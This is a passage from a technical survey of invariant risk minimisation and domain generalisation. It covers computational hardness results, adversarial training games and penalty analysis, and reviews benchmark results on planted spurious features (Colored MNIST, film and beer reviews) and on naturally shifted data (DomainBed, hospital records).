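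Below that margin, no algorithm can reliably get the benefit, even with two candidates and unlimited training data. A margin of 0.01 therefore requires about 100 target labels, ignoring constants and the logarithm. Simple cross-validation may need a margin of order 1/√n, where n is the number of target labels, so the same 0.01 margin would require about 10,000. Kostin and colleagues achieve the better rate by repeatedly narrowing the set of plausible candidates. They also show that large structural shifts produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the target differs most from the training data.

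The two results differ because Kostin and colleagues need target labels only to choose from a short list. In the worst case that Dwork and colleagues consider, nothing narrows the class in advance.

Labels may also be missing in the training environments. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (Jia and Bradic, 2026) replaces the missing labels with a model's predictions and corrects the objective for the resulting bias. Its error bounds for linear models depend on the share of missing labels and the quality of the predictions.

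### Finding an invariant set is NP-hard

FAIR's error bound shows that limited data need not be the main obstacle, but the bound applies only to the exact solution of FAIR's game. Finding that solution can require searching exponentially many subsets of variables. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid this problem in general unless P = NP.

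The problem has two environments and assumes unlimited data, so the algorithm receives the exact covariances of the inputs with each other and with the label. It must decide whether any set of variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. Checking one set takes only two regressions, but deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it.

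The proof translates a known NP-hard problem, 3SAT, into a regression problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "v₁ or not v₂ or v₅", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The translation works as follows:

1. Each clause becomes seven regression variables, one for each way of satisfying it. One extra variable brings the total for k clauses to 7k + 1.
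2. In the first environment, the variables are uncorrelated and every coefficient is 1, whichever set is chosen.
3. In the second environment, two variables are correlated if they belong to the same clause or give the same v opposite values. The coefficients all equal 1 only if the set contains the extra variable and exactly k others, with no such conflict among them.

An invariant set therefore represents one way of satisfying each clause, with choices that are consistent across clauses. Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one invariant set.

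This one-to-one match matters for the second part of the theorem. Gu and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard even under a linear version of FAIR's identification condition, so the difficulty does not come only from having many competing invariant sets. This proof, however, uses a randomised translation that starts from formulas with at most one solution.

Approximate solutions are also hard to compute. If P ≠ NP, then for any fixed c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative error below d⁻ᶜ, where d is the number of variables. More data cannot remove this limit. In sparse regression, by contrast, fast methods achieve a reasonable, though not optimal, error.

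These are worst-case results about selecting from a list of variables, and they do not show that a typical dataset is hard. FAIR's soft gates often work in practice, although they are not guaranteed to find the best solution.

### A relaxation with a computing budget

Gu and colleagues also propose a method that is fast when the invariant structure is simple. It minimises half the pooled squared error plus γ Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|, where βⱼ is the coefficient of variable j. To find the weight wⱼ, the method measures how much the regression on each set of at most k variables that includes j varies between environments, and takes the smallest value. With 70 variables and k = 2, this requires examining 2,485 sets instead of about 10²¹. The remaining problem is convex, so standard software can solve it.

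If every variable in the invariant set S* belongs to some invariant set of at most k variables, then each variable in S* has zero weight in the penalty. A large enough γ then removes all spurious variables and leaves the invariant predictor. If some variable in S* is invariant only in combination with many others, a small budget k penalises it too.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' numerical example, X₁ is invariant by itself, so k = 1 is enough. With the variables scaled as the method requires, the weight is 0 for X₁ and 0.061 for X₂. At γ = 0 the solution matches ERM's, with coefficients of 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂. At γ = 22 the coefficients are 0.53 and 0.47, and above about γ = 44 only X₁ remains. Because the change is gradual, an intermediate γ keeps part of the spurious feature's predictive value, which is useful when the target may resemble the training data. FAIR instead tends to include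 or exclude a variable entirely.

### Why alternating updates can miss the equilibrium

Another difficulty for methods with neural adversaries is that gradient steps by two opposing players may not converge. For example, suppose one player chooses x to minimise xy and the adversary chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium grows by 0.5% per step and is 145 times as large after 1,000 steps. If they take turns, they circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

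Subtracting ½y² from the value makes both versions converge at this step size, because it gives the adversary a definite best reply, y = x. The squared term in FAIR's adversary has a similar effect, but it does not guarantee convergence when both players are neural networks.

In the game from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, the environments' coefficients never settled when X₂ was the only feature. In *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020) prove that a version of this game in which two environments share the sum of their coefficients has an equilibrium only if ordinary regression gives the same coefficients in both.

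If every coefficient is kept between −B and B, the game always has an equilibrium. This equilibrium provably takes a simple form when every feature whose coefficient differs between the two environments is uncorrelated with all other features. For each such feature, the shared predictor's coefficient is zero if the environments' own coefficients have opposite signs, and the one closer to zero if the signs agree. If the environments take turns playing exact best responses, they reach this equilibrium in at most 2B/Δ rounds, where Δ is the smallest nonzero difference between their coefficients.

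In the example with X₂ alone, the environments' own coefficients are 0.952 and 0.976. With B = 2, one player's coefficient rises by 0.023 per round until it reaches 2, after about 86 rounds. The other player's then settles at −1.048, and the shared coefficient is 0.952. This is close to the 0.968 that ERM would give, so the game converges but offers almost no protection if X₂'s correlation with the target later reverses.

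The protection is much better when the spurious coefficients differ in sign between environments. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, if a hidden common cause produces the spurious features and these features are uncorrelated, the bounded game's predictor is closer to the ideal one than ERM's, apart from degenerate cases. It equals the ideal predictor if all the spurious coefficients change sign between environments. In a test with one causal feature and one effect of the label, which the theory does not cover, the ideal coefficients were 1 and 0. The bounded game gave 0.95 and 0.05, IRM gave 0.63 and 0.44, and ERM gave 0.34 and 0.67.

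### An adversary that lags behind

In FAIR's game, an undertrained adversary can understate the penalty. If the average residual is r, the true penalty is ½r². An adversary that starts at zero and takes three steps of size 0.1 reaches 0.27r, so the measured penalty is 47% of the true one.

If the adversary lags behind the predictor, the measured penalty can even become negative. Suppose the adversary has learned to output r, and the predictor then changes so that the residual is −r. The measured penalty is then −1.5r², although the true penalty is still ½r². The predictor can therefore lower its objective without becoming more invariant, by changing faster than the adversary adapts.

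Regularising the adversary has a related effect. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse a linear discriminator with a penalty on the size of its weights. Doubling that penalty halves the pressure to remove a feature that the model barely uses.

### Conflict between the loss and the penalty

IRMv1 has no adversary to train, but its prediction loss and penalty often conflict. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats them as separate objectives. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution is at least as good on both and better on one.

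In Kamath and colleagues' example, the right predictor is 0.8X₁, but the misleading predictor has an IRMv1 penalty of zero and a lower training loss. The right predictor is therefore not Pareto optimal for these two objectives, and no penalty weight or training schedule can make it the best solution.

Chen and colleagues add a third objective, V-REx, which is the variance of the risk across environments. The right predictor has the same risk in every environment, so its variance is zero. They prove that, for this family of two-feature problems, the two penalties together select the same predictors as IRM's original constraint. The misleading predictor's risks are 0.151 and 0.167, a variance of 0.00007, so the weight on V-REx must still exceed about 300 before 0.8X₁ has a lower objective value than the misleading predictor.

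Adding the objectives with fixed weights can also miss Pareto optimal solutions. Suppose three predictors have losses of 0, 0.6 and 1, and penalties of 1, 0.6 and 0. The middle one may be the best compromise, but no choice of weights gives it the lowest weighted sum. Chen and colleagues' optimiser therefore adapts the weights during training. They found that IRMv1 with fixed weights needed extensive tuning of both the penalty weight and the length of the initial training period without the penalty.

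### What happens when a feature begins to be learned

Wang and colleagues explain part of this sensitivity with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. The theory expands the energy in powers of the magnetisation near zero. Wang and colleagues expand the training objective in the same way, for a feature that the model has barely begun to use.

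They write the feature's weight in the predictor as β = wθ, a product of two parameters, as in a simple two-layer network. Second-order terms in w and θ determine whether the feature stays at zero or starts to grow. Fourth-order terms mainly determine how large it becomes. Let a be the feature's average product with the label, m its average square, μ the strength of ordinary weight decay and s its sensitivity to the environment. A penalty of strength λ₂ that acts at second order and one of strength λ₄ that acts at fourth order give the final weight:

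|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂s))) / (m + λ₄s).

With a = 0.5, m = 2.25, μ = 0.2 and s = 1, the feature's weight is 0.133 without a penalty. A second-order penalty reduces the weight to zero once λ₂ exceeds 1.05. A fourth-order penalty of strength 10 reduces it only to 0.024, and no finite strength reduces it to zero.

| Penalty | Lowest order | Predicted effect on a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
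| Matching average features | Second | Disappears at a finite strength |
| Environment discriminator | Second, partly offset at fourth | Unstable, with large differences between training runs |
| V-REx | Fourth, if the environments are equally hard without the feature | Shrinks gradually |
| IRMv1 | Fourth | Shrinks unevenly, with possible sharp drops at large strengths |

IRMv1's penalty is the average over environments of (c_eβ − q_eβ²)², where c_e is the average product of the feature and the label in environment e, and q_e is the average square of the feature. When β is small, the penalty is approximately β² times the average of c_e². Since β is a product of two weights, this is fourth order in the weights, so IRMv1 cannot stop a spurious feature from starting to grow, however large the penalty coefficient λ is.

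The penalty can be positive even for stable features. Suppose a feature has c_e = q_e = 1 in every environment, so the right weight is β = 1. The penalty is zero at β = 0 and β = 1, but positive in between. With half the squared error as the loss and λ = 100, gradient descent that starts at β = 1 stays there, but if it starts near zero it gets stuck at β = 0.005, and the model hardly uses a perfectly stable feature. An initial period without the penalty prevents this, but it also lets the model learn the spurious features.

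Small samples create a similar danger for second-order penalties. Wang and colleagues matched average features across environments, using a stable feature whose true average was the same in every environment. With 256 examples per environment, chance differences gave this feature a measured sensitivity of 0.029, against 5.1 for the spurious feature. With 8,192 examples, its measured sensitivity fell to 0.0005. If both features have a = 0.5 and μ = 0.2, the penalty removes the spurious feature at a strength of about 0.2 with either sample size. It also removes the stable feature at a strength of about 37 with the smaller sample and about 2,000 with the larger one.

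The predicted patterns also appeared in small neural networks with one to three hidden layers, but at different penalty strengths. A developer cannot simply calculate the right strength in advance, because data from finitely many environments do not uniquely determine how sensitive each feature is.

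## Experiments with planted spurious features

In most real data, nobody knows exactly which features are spurious, so it is hard to tell whether a method has removed them. When researchers plant a spurious feature themselves, they know which predictor is right, how accurate it can be, and how strongly the planted feature predicts the label in each environment.

### Punctuation in film reviews

Chang and colleagues tested their three-player game on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. They split the 25,000 training reviews at random into two environments and added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review. The punctuation matched the label (comma for positive, full stop for negative) 90% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second.

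They divided the other 25,000 reviews into a validation set, where the punctuation matched the label 50% of the time, and a test set, where it matched 10% or 30% of the time. A rule based only on the punctuation would therefore be right for 80% of the training reviews, 50% of the validation reviews and 20% of the test reviews. The baseline was ordinary passage selection, which picks the most predictive words without testing for invariance.

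| Method | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test reviews with the punctuation highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | 78.90% | 72.25% | 78.24% |
| Three-player game | 86.65% | 87.05% | 0.00% |

The last column is the most direct evidence, because the label predictor receives only the highlighted words and so cannot rely on punctuation that isn't highlighted. Ordinary selection did far better than 20% on the test set, so it must have used some of the real words too.

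The validation data make this result less impressive. Chang and colleagues used them to choose the penalty weight λ, the limits on passage length and the number of training epochs. The punctuation predicts nothing in these data, so choosing the settings with the best validation accuracy already favours models that ignore it. Ordinary selection had the same validation data but no invariance penalty to adjust. The experiment doesn't test whether the game would have worked with validation reviews that resembled the training reviews.

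The two training environments were also easy to tell apart. With one mark per text, the predictive penalty for the punctuation alone is 0.032 nats, about 28 times the penalty for the overall verdict in the beer example.

### Beer reviews with correlated scores

For their second test, Chang and colleagues selected data to strengthen real correlations. Beer reviewers score appearance, aroma and palate separately, but a beer that scores well on one usually scores well on the others. A model can therefore predict the aroma score from a passage about taste. In about 1,000 of the reviews, people have labelled which aspect each sentence discusses, and these labels serve as the correct answers.

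To build environments, Chang and colleagues used linear regression to predict each aspect's score from the other aspects' scores. They drew 5,000 reviews for the first training environment from the quarter with the smallest errors, where the scores are most strongly correlated, and 5,000 for the second from the next quarter. The validation reviews came from the half with the largest errors, so here too the validation data had already shifted from the training data.

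This comparison also included a second rival method, which trains an extra predictor on the words the selector leaves out and penalises the selector if that predictor does well. Chang and colleagues had excluded it from the film-review test because the selector would have to highlight the punctuation to stop the extra predictor from inferring the label from it.

The table gives F1 scores against the human annotations. F1 combines the share of highlighted words that are relevant with the share of relevant words that the method highlights.

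| Aspect and passage length | Ordinary selection | Rival with extra predictor | Three-player game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10 words | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 |
| Appearance, 20 words | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
| Appearance, 30 words | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
| Aroma, 10 words | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| Aroma, 20 words | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
| Aroma, 30 words | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 |
| Palate, 10 words | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 |
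| Palate, 20 words | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
| Palate, 30 words | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

The game scored highest in eight of the nine cases. The exception was aroma with ten words, where the competing method led by 0.21, a gap too small to mean much without error bars. In a separate test, people read only the highlighted words and guessed which aspect the model had been trained on. They guessed most accurately with the game's passages at every length.

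Most of this advantage does not show in the accuracy figures. With 20 highlighted words for appearance, the rival predicted the score correctly for 82.6% of validation reviews and the game for 81.3%, but only 16% of the rival's highlighted words were about appearance, against 58% of the game's. The aspects were evidently still correlated strongly enough in the validation data for text about another aspect to predict the appearance score.

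### Colored MNIST

The best-known planted feature is the colour in Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the digit red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colours with a probability of 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

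Because of the second step, a predictor that ignores colour can be right at most 75% of the time, even if it recognises every digit. Its accuracy should not be much lower in testing than in training. Colour alone predicts the label correctly for 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images.

Ahuja and colleagues rebuilt the dataset to test their game between environments. One version of the game left the input unchanged, and the other learned a representation of it. Both papers averaged ten runs, and the ± figures are standard deviations.

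| Experiment | Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | ERM | 87.4% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| | IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| | ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |
| Ahuja and colleagues | ERM | 84.9% | 10.5 ± 0.7% |
| | IRMv1 | 59.3% | 62.8 ± 9.6% |
| | Game, unchanged input | 63.4% | 59.9 ± 2.7% |
| | Game, learned representation | 64.0% | 49.1 ± 3.4% |
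| | ERM on grey images | 71.8% | 71.4 ± 0.7% |

IRMv1 removed most of the reliance on colour in both papers. The game did not beat IRMv1 on average, but the game's results varied less between runs. Huh and Baidya found that IRMv1's results depend heavily on the optimisation method.

Ahuja and colleagues planted similar features in three more datasets: coloured pictures of clothes, coloured geometric shapes, and pictures of clothes with a small patch of noise whose position predicts the label. Each cell gives training accuracy, then test accuracy.

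| Dataset | IRMv1 | Game, unchanged input | Game, learned representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured clothes | 75.0%, 55.3% | 62.3%, 69.3% | 69.0%, 70.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 52.7%, 51.8% | 53.4%, 48.6% | 56.3%, 50.0% |
| Clothes with noise patches | 52.6%, 63.9% | 51.5%, 62.0% | 47.7%, 61.5% |

Some of these results are less encouraging than they look beside ERM's. On the coloured shapes, all three methods scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while ERM on uncoloured shapes reached 67%. The three methods had stopped using the colour but had not learned the shape. On the noise patches, all three were at least ten points more accurate in testing than in training. A predictor that ignored the patch would do about equally well in both, so these models probably used the patch in reverse, which raises accuracy in the test environment.

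The game's stopping rule may contribute to this. On the coloured clothes, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the shared predictor relied on colour, and about 75%, when it mostly did not. The environment with the weaker colour relation pushed the predictor away from colour, and the other pushed it back. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when accuracy fell below a threshold they set by looking at the accuracy plot. This rule requires knowing that the low-accuracy state is better, which they knew because they had planted the colour.

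Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper on total variation uses a test with the same name, but it isn't comparable because it has ten classes and coloured backgrounds, and the methods receive no environment labels. ZIN, which infers the environments, reached 95.0%, and a version in which an adversary also sets the penalty weight reached 96.7%.

### The gap between environments and the penalty weight

In Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label for 10% of images in one training environment and 20% in the other. We can calculate what would happen at other rates. Under Chang and colleagues' objective with h(t) = t, a perfect adversary and unlimited data, a representation with both digit and colour has a loss of 0.354 nats, against 0.562 for the digit alone. The penalty on using colour must therefore exceed 0.208 nats for the objective to favour the digit alone.

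| Colour error in the two environments | Penalty for using digit and colour (nats) | λ needed to prefer the digit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 14% and 16% | 0.0003 | about 620 |
| 10% and 20% | 0.0085 | about 24 |
| 5% and 25% | 0.037 | about 6 |

The average colour error is 15% in every row, so colour is equally useful to ERM throughout. Halving the gap makes the required λ roughly four times as large. A small gap is also harder to estimate, because chance differences in a finite sample can easily exceed 0.0003 nats, and a λ of 620 would magnify those differences too.

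### Simulations in which the causes are known

To test FAIR, Gu and colleagues simulated causal systems with 70 input variables in two environments. The label had at least five direct causes and at least five direct effects. The label's mechanism changed only in its amount of noise between environments, but they drew new random mechanisms for all the other variables in the second environment. They fixed the penalty weight γ at 36 and repeated each experiment 50 times.

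The squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients measures how far a method is from the right predictor. For least squares on the pooled data, the median stayed at about 1.5 regardless of sample size, so the method was converging to the wrong coefficients. FAIR's median was about 0.01 with 1,000 examples per environment. With 5,000 and a final refit on the selected variables, its median was very close to that of a regression given the true causes in advance.

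This is an easy test of γ = 36, which is far too small for Arjovsky and colleagues' two-variable example, where the spurious relation barely changed. Redrawing nearly every mechanism probably changes the spurious relations far more, so a modest penalty is enough.

In a smaller simulation with 15 variables, only FAIR and a closely related linear method approached the true coefficients as the data grew. IRM, invariant causal prediction and anchor regression did not. IRMv1 did better in Arjovsky and colleagues' own simulations, where the label had ten causes and ten effects. Across eight designs, some with hidden common causes or scrambled inputs, its coefficients were usually orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM's. The researchers used one of their three environments to choose λ.

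Gu and colleagues also tested FAIR on a physical device, a tunnel in which light passes through two rotating polarising filters. The task was to predict an infrared sensor's reading from 11 other variables, five of which are its direct causes: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The second environment contained weak disturbances to the other sensors. With 1,000 examples from each environment, FAIR with neural networks recovered the five causes. The linear version missed the two angles, because the transmitted light depends on the squared cosine of the angle between the filters. A nonlinear version of invariant causal prediction selected no variables.

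The researchers then disturbed one sensor at a time more strongly. A network trained on the true causes explained about 91% of the variance each time, and FAIR's refitted network did almost as well. A network trained on all the variables did better than both unless the one spurious sensor was disturbed, in which case its explained variance fell by about 20 percentage points.

The third test used pictures of birds with planted backgrounds. In the first training environment, 95% of water birds appeared on water and 90% of land birds on land. These rates were 75% and 70% in the second environment, and both were 2% in the test data. Every method fitted a linear classifier to 500 features from a pretrained image network. FAIR performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on birds with random backgrounds. Although they were trained on both environments, IRM and a method that minimises the worst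 group's loss did worse than ordinary training on the second environment alone.

As described earlier, FAIR needs the stable variables to be recorded separately. In the bird experiment, features from a pretrained network were apparently separate enough.

### Total variation, tail reweighting and synthetic environments

Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a label that agrees with an invariant feature 80% of the time. A spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the training period and 90% in the second, before noise is added. In the four test environments, it agrees with the label 99.9%, 80%, 20% and 0.1% of the time. The table gives averages over ten runs.

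| Method | Environment labels supplied? | Mean accuracy | Worst-environment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Yes | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Total variation, fixed λ | Yes | 87.1% | 86.2% |
| Total variation, adversary sets λ | Yes | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| ZIN | No | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| ZIN, adversary sets λ | No | 89.2% | 88.6% |

Letting an adversary set λ improved accuracy by two points with environment labels and ten without. But the printed design cannot produce the reported accuracies. Across the four test environments, the spurious feature agrees with the label 50% of the time on average, so it carries no information about the label overall, and no fixed predictor can have a mean accuracy above 80%. One of the printed settings is probably wrong. For example, the limit would be 90% if the invariant feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The ranking of the methods may still hold, but we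 can't tell how close any of them came to the best possible result.

The 2025 paper also used photographs of faces, selected so that smiling correlated with gender. The adversarial λ raised mean accuracy from 77.5% to 79.5% and worst-environment accuracy from 74.6% to 75.6%. On land cover and income data, it raised the worst result by one to three points.

The 2026 paper on tail reweighting, by Wang and colleagues, reports only 76.9% and 72.8% for the same method on the same task, and 76.8% and 73.6% for tail reweighting. The gap between the two papers' results for the same method is therefore larger than tail reweighting's improvement over it in the 2026 paper.

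The 2026 paper's main simulation again has an invariant feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time. It compares applying the adversary's weights to both the prediction loss and the invariance penalty with applying them to the loss alone. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Setting | Spurious agreement in training | Spurious agreement in testing | Weights in the loss only | Weights in both |
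|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% and 85% | 30% and 10% | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| Medium | 98% and 90% | 20% and 1% | 65.0% | 70.5% |
| Hard | 99.9% and 90% | 20% and 0.1% | 60.5% | 68.4% |

Using the same weights in both places helped most in the hard setting. The gap between training environments stays at eight to ten points, so it cannot explain the falling accuracy. The spurious feature does become more predictive in training and reverse more completely in testing, and the feature noise also changes.

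A later experiment repeated the hard setting five times, on new data each time. Accuracy in the worst environment averaged 42.3%, with a standard deviation of 22.1 points. This measure differs from worst-group accuracy, but a spread this wide means three runs are too few to say how well the method works. The comparison between methods was more consistent, with tail reweighting having higher overall test accuracy than V-REx in all five runs, by 2.3 points on average.

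The adversary's settings mattered more than the strength of the invariance penalty. Raising the penalty's scale from 1 to 100 changed worst-case test accuracy by only 0.12 points. A fast adversary with a weak limit on how far it could concentrate its weights (β = 0.05) put nearly all the weight on a tiny fraction of the examples. Training collapsed in all five runs with these settings, but never at β = 10.

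Yang and colleagues tested their synthetic environments on simulated data from a single source. Their method recovered the causal function and stayed accurate when they intervened on variables that the label affects. The simulations satisfied the method's main assumption about the noise in the label, so they support the algorithm but don't show how often real data meet the assumption. Yang and colleagues note that the causal part of this assumption can't be tested from one distribution. They also applied the method to gene-perturbation data from several environments, combined with a penalty on the extra risk in each environment. The combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

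### Which data choose the penalty weight

Colored MNIST shows why validation data matter so much. Suppose a developer trains one model that predicts from colour and another that recognises the digit perfectly, then keeps the one with the higher validation accuracy.

| Validation data | Colour model | Digit model | Model kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both training environments | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Only the environment with weaker colour | 80% | 75% | Colour |
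| Images with random colours | 50% | 75% | Digit |
| The test environment | 10% | 75% | Digit |

Holding out one training environment for validation still selects the wrong model. The digit model is selected only if colour matches the label in fewer than 75% of the validation images, and a developer who had such data would already know a lot about how colour can fail. Chang and colleagues' film reviews correspond to the third row.

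Validation data can also fail to distinguish between settings at all. When Wang and colleagues varied the penalty in the 2026 paper on house prices, the worst validation error stayed between 0.353 and 0.354 while the worst test error ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

### Choices built into the designs

A planted feature is usually one simple cue, such as a colour or a punctuation mark, whose relation to the label changes between the training environments. Both choices suit these methods. When that relation stayed fixed in training, in a small example about beer reviews by Chang and colleagues, their objective favoured keeping the spurious feature. Kamath and colleagues also showed that IRMv1's weak test is sufficient over a range of label noise that happens to include the 25% used in Colored MNIST.

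Results on Colored MNIST cannot show which kind of invariance to enforce. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that matching the distribution of features within each label across environments could in principle solve it equally well, because the frequencies of the digits and labels are the same in every environment. Federici and colleagues had to change those frequencies before the two kinds of invariance gave different results.

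The reversal at test time is also extreme. If colour matched the label in 80% of the test images, down from 85% in training, the colour model would still be five percentage points more accurate than a perfect digit reader, and removing colour would seem to be a mistake.

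## Tests on naturally shifted data

When researchers plant a feature in the data, they deliberately reverse its correlation with the label at test time. Photographs from a new camera or records from a new hospital also differ from the training data, but nobody knows in advance which relations have changed or by how much. On such data, IRM and the adversarial methods have rarely beaten well-tuned ERM, and researchers disagree about why.

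### DomainBed

Early papers compared methods using different networks, data splits and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test suite, DomainBed. It hides one environment at a time, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the hidden one. It tries 20 random settings of each method's hyperparameters, which are choices fixed before training, such as the penalty weight. The researchers ran the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks.

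Two of the seven datasets contain altered digits, and the other five contain natural shifts. VLCS combines four photo collections, while PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles. Terra Incognita contains the wildlife-camera pictures from Beery and colleagues. The table gives percentage accuracy in the hidden environments.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
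|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 |
| IRM | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 |
| Marginal adversary | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 |
| Class-conditional adversary | 78.2 | 82.8 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 38.9 |

ERM is clearly ahead only on DomainNet. On Terra Incognita, the dataset most like the cow-on-the-beach example, all three invariance methods did slightly better than ERM, but the standard errors are 0.4 to 0.8 points.

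Much of ERM's high accuracy came from improvements to standard training. Li and colleagues' class discriminators had reached 69.3% on PACS. DomainBed's ERM reached 85.7% with a larger pretrained network and random cropping, flipping and recolouring of the training images. The class-conditional adversary did worse than ERM under the same conditions.

The rule for choosing hyperparameters also matters. DomainBed compares three:

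- Training-environment validation picks the settings with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- Leave-one-environment-out validation hides each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on average in the hidden ones.
- Test-environment validation uses labelled data from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for comparison but don't consider it a valid way to benchmark methods.

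Averaging their results over the five natural datasets gives:

| Rule | ERM | IRM | Marginal adversary | Class-conditional adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 63.8 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Leave one environment out | 62.9 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| Test environment | 65.3 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

ERM comes first under every rule. Averaged over all seven datasets, IRM beats ERM under the third rule, 69.2% to 68.9%, but only because of its large lead on Colored MNIST.

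Tuning ERM on the test environment instead of the training environments raised its accuracy on Terra Incognita from 47.2% to 52.7%. With tuning on the training environments, the best and worst of the nine methods in the study were only 3.2 points apart. A researcher who tuned a new method on the test environment and ERM on the training environments could therefore report a large gain even if the new method were no better than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for model selection.

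One objection is that DomainBed averages over hidden environments, while IRM aims to lower the largest risk. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints DomainBed's later results for each environment, which allow a rough check. In the hardest PACS environment, sketches, ERM reached 79.3% accuracy, IRM 76.1% and both adversarial methods 73.5%. In the hardest VLCS collection, ERM reached 64.3%, IRM 64.9% and both adversarial methods 65.1%. Judging by the worst environment instead of the average therefore makes the invariance methods look slightly better on VLCS but worse on PACS.

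### Results from 2026

ERM still matches or beats IRM in recent comparisons, but the size of the gap varies. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* gives averages over PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet of 59.8% for ERM and 52.2% for both IRM and the marginal adversary. The 2020 averages on the same datasets were 60.4% for ERM, 58.7% for IRM and 59.2% for the marginal adversary. Because ERM's result has barely changed, the much lower figures for the other two methods probably reflect how they were tuned or run.

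Some methods in the same comparison beat ERM. Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across environments, reached 60.8%, so one kind of invariance penalty helped a little. SAGM, which looks for solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change, had the best result with this network, at 61.9%. ERM also reached 61.9% when the researchers replaced the network with a small vision transformer, although its accuracy on Terra Incognita fell from 47.2% to 42.0%.

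In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), ERM and IRM scored almost the same, with 62.2% each on PACS, 74.3% and 74.5% on VLCS, and 56.5% and 56.1% on Office-Home. The paper's method, which adapts to the causal structure instead of assuming one kind of invariance, gained 2.1 to 4.2 points on these datasets. But when the researchers fine-tuned the whole image network and held out the photographs in PACS, all three methods scored between 95.0% and 95.2%. The network had been pretrained on similar photographs, which left little room for any objective to help.

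Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, extended this kind of test to video, sound and other combined inputs. They trained 7,402 networks on action recognition, motor faults and sentiment analysis, and found that specialised methods generally improved only marginally on ERM. IRM was not among the nine methods, but one of them, JAT, uses gradient reversal to hide the environment.

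| Task and inputs | ERM | JAT | Best method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, video and sound | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

JAT beat ERM by 0.5 to 4.1 points in all ten of the study's averages for training on several environments, a better result than adversarial methods had in DomainBed. But eight of the ten averages come from the same two datasets, and methods without an environment adversary had the best result in all ten. The gains could therefore come from handling several kinds of input better.

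### An adversary and an invariance penalty across hospitals

*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Hospitals order different tests and record diagnoses differently, so a model can learn a hospital's practices along with its patients' physiology. Zhang and Li trained models on health records from three hospital systems and tested them on a fourth, predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours.

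The objective adds two terms to the prediction loss. The first comes from an adversary trained to identify the hospital from the representation, and the second penalises the squared distance between the best final predictors for different hospitals. The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

| Method | AUROC at the new hospital |
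|---|---|
| Masked pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.812 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.819 |
| Invariance penalty without the adversary | 0.831 |
| Adversary without the invariance penalty | 0.834 |
| Both | 0.842 |

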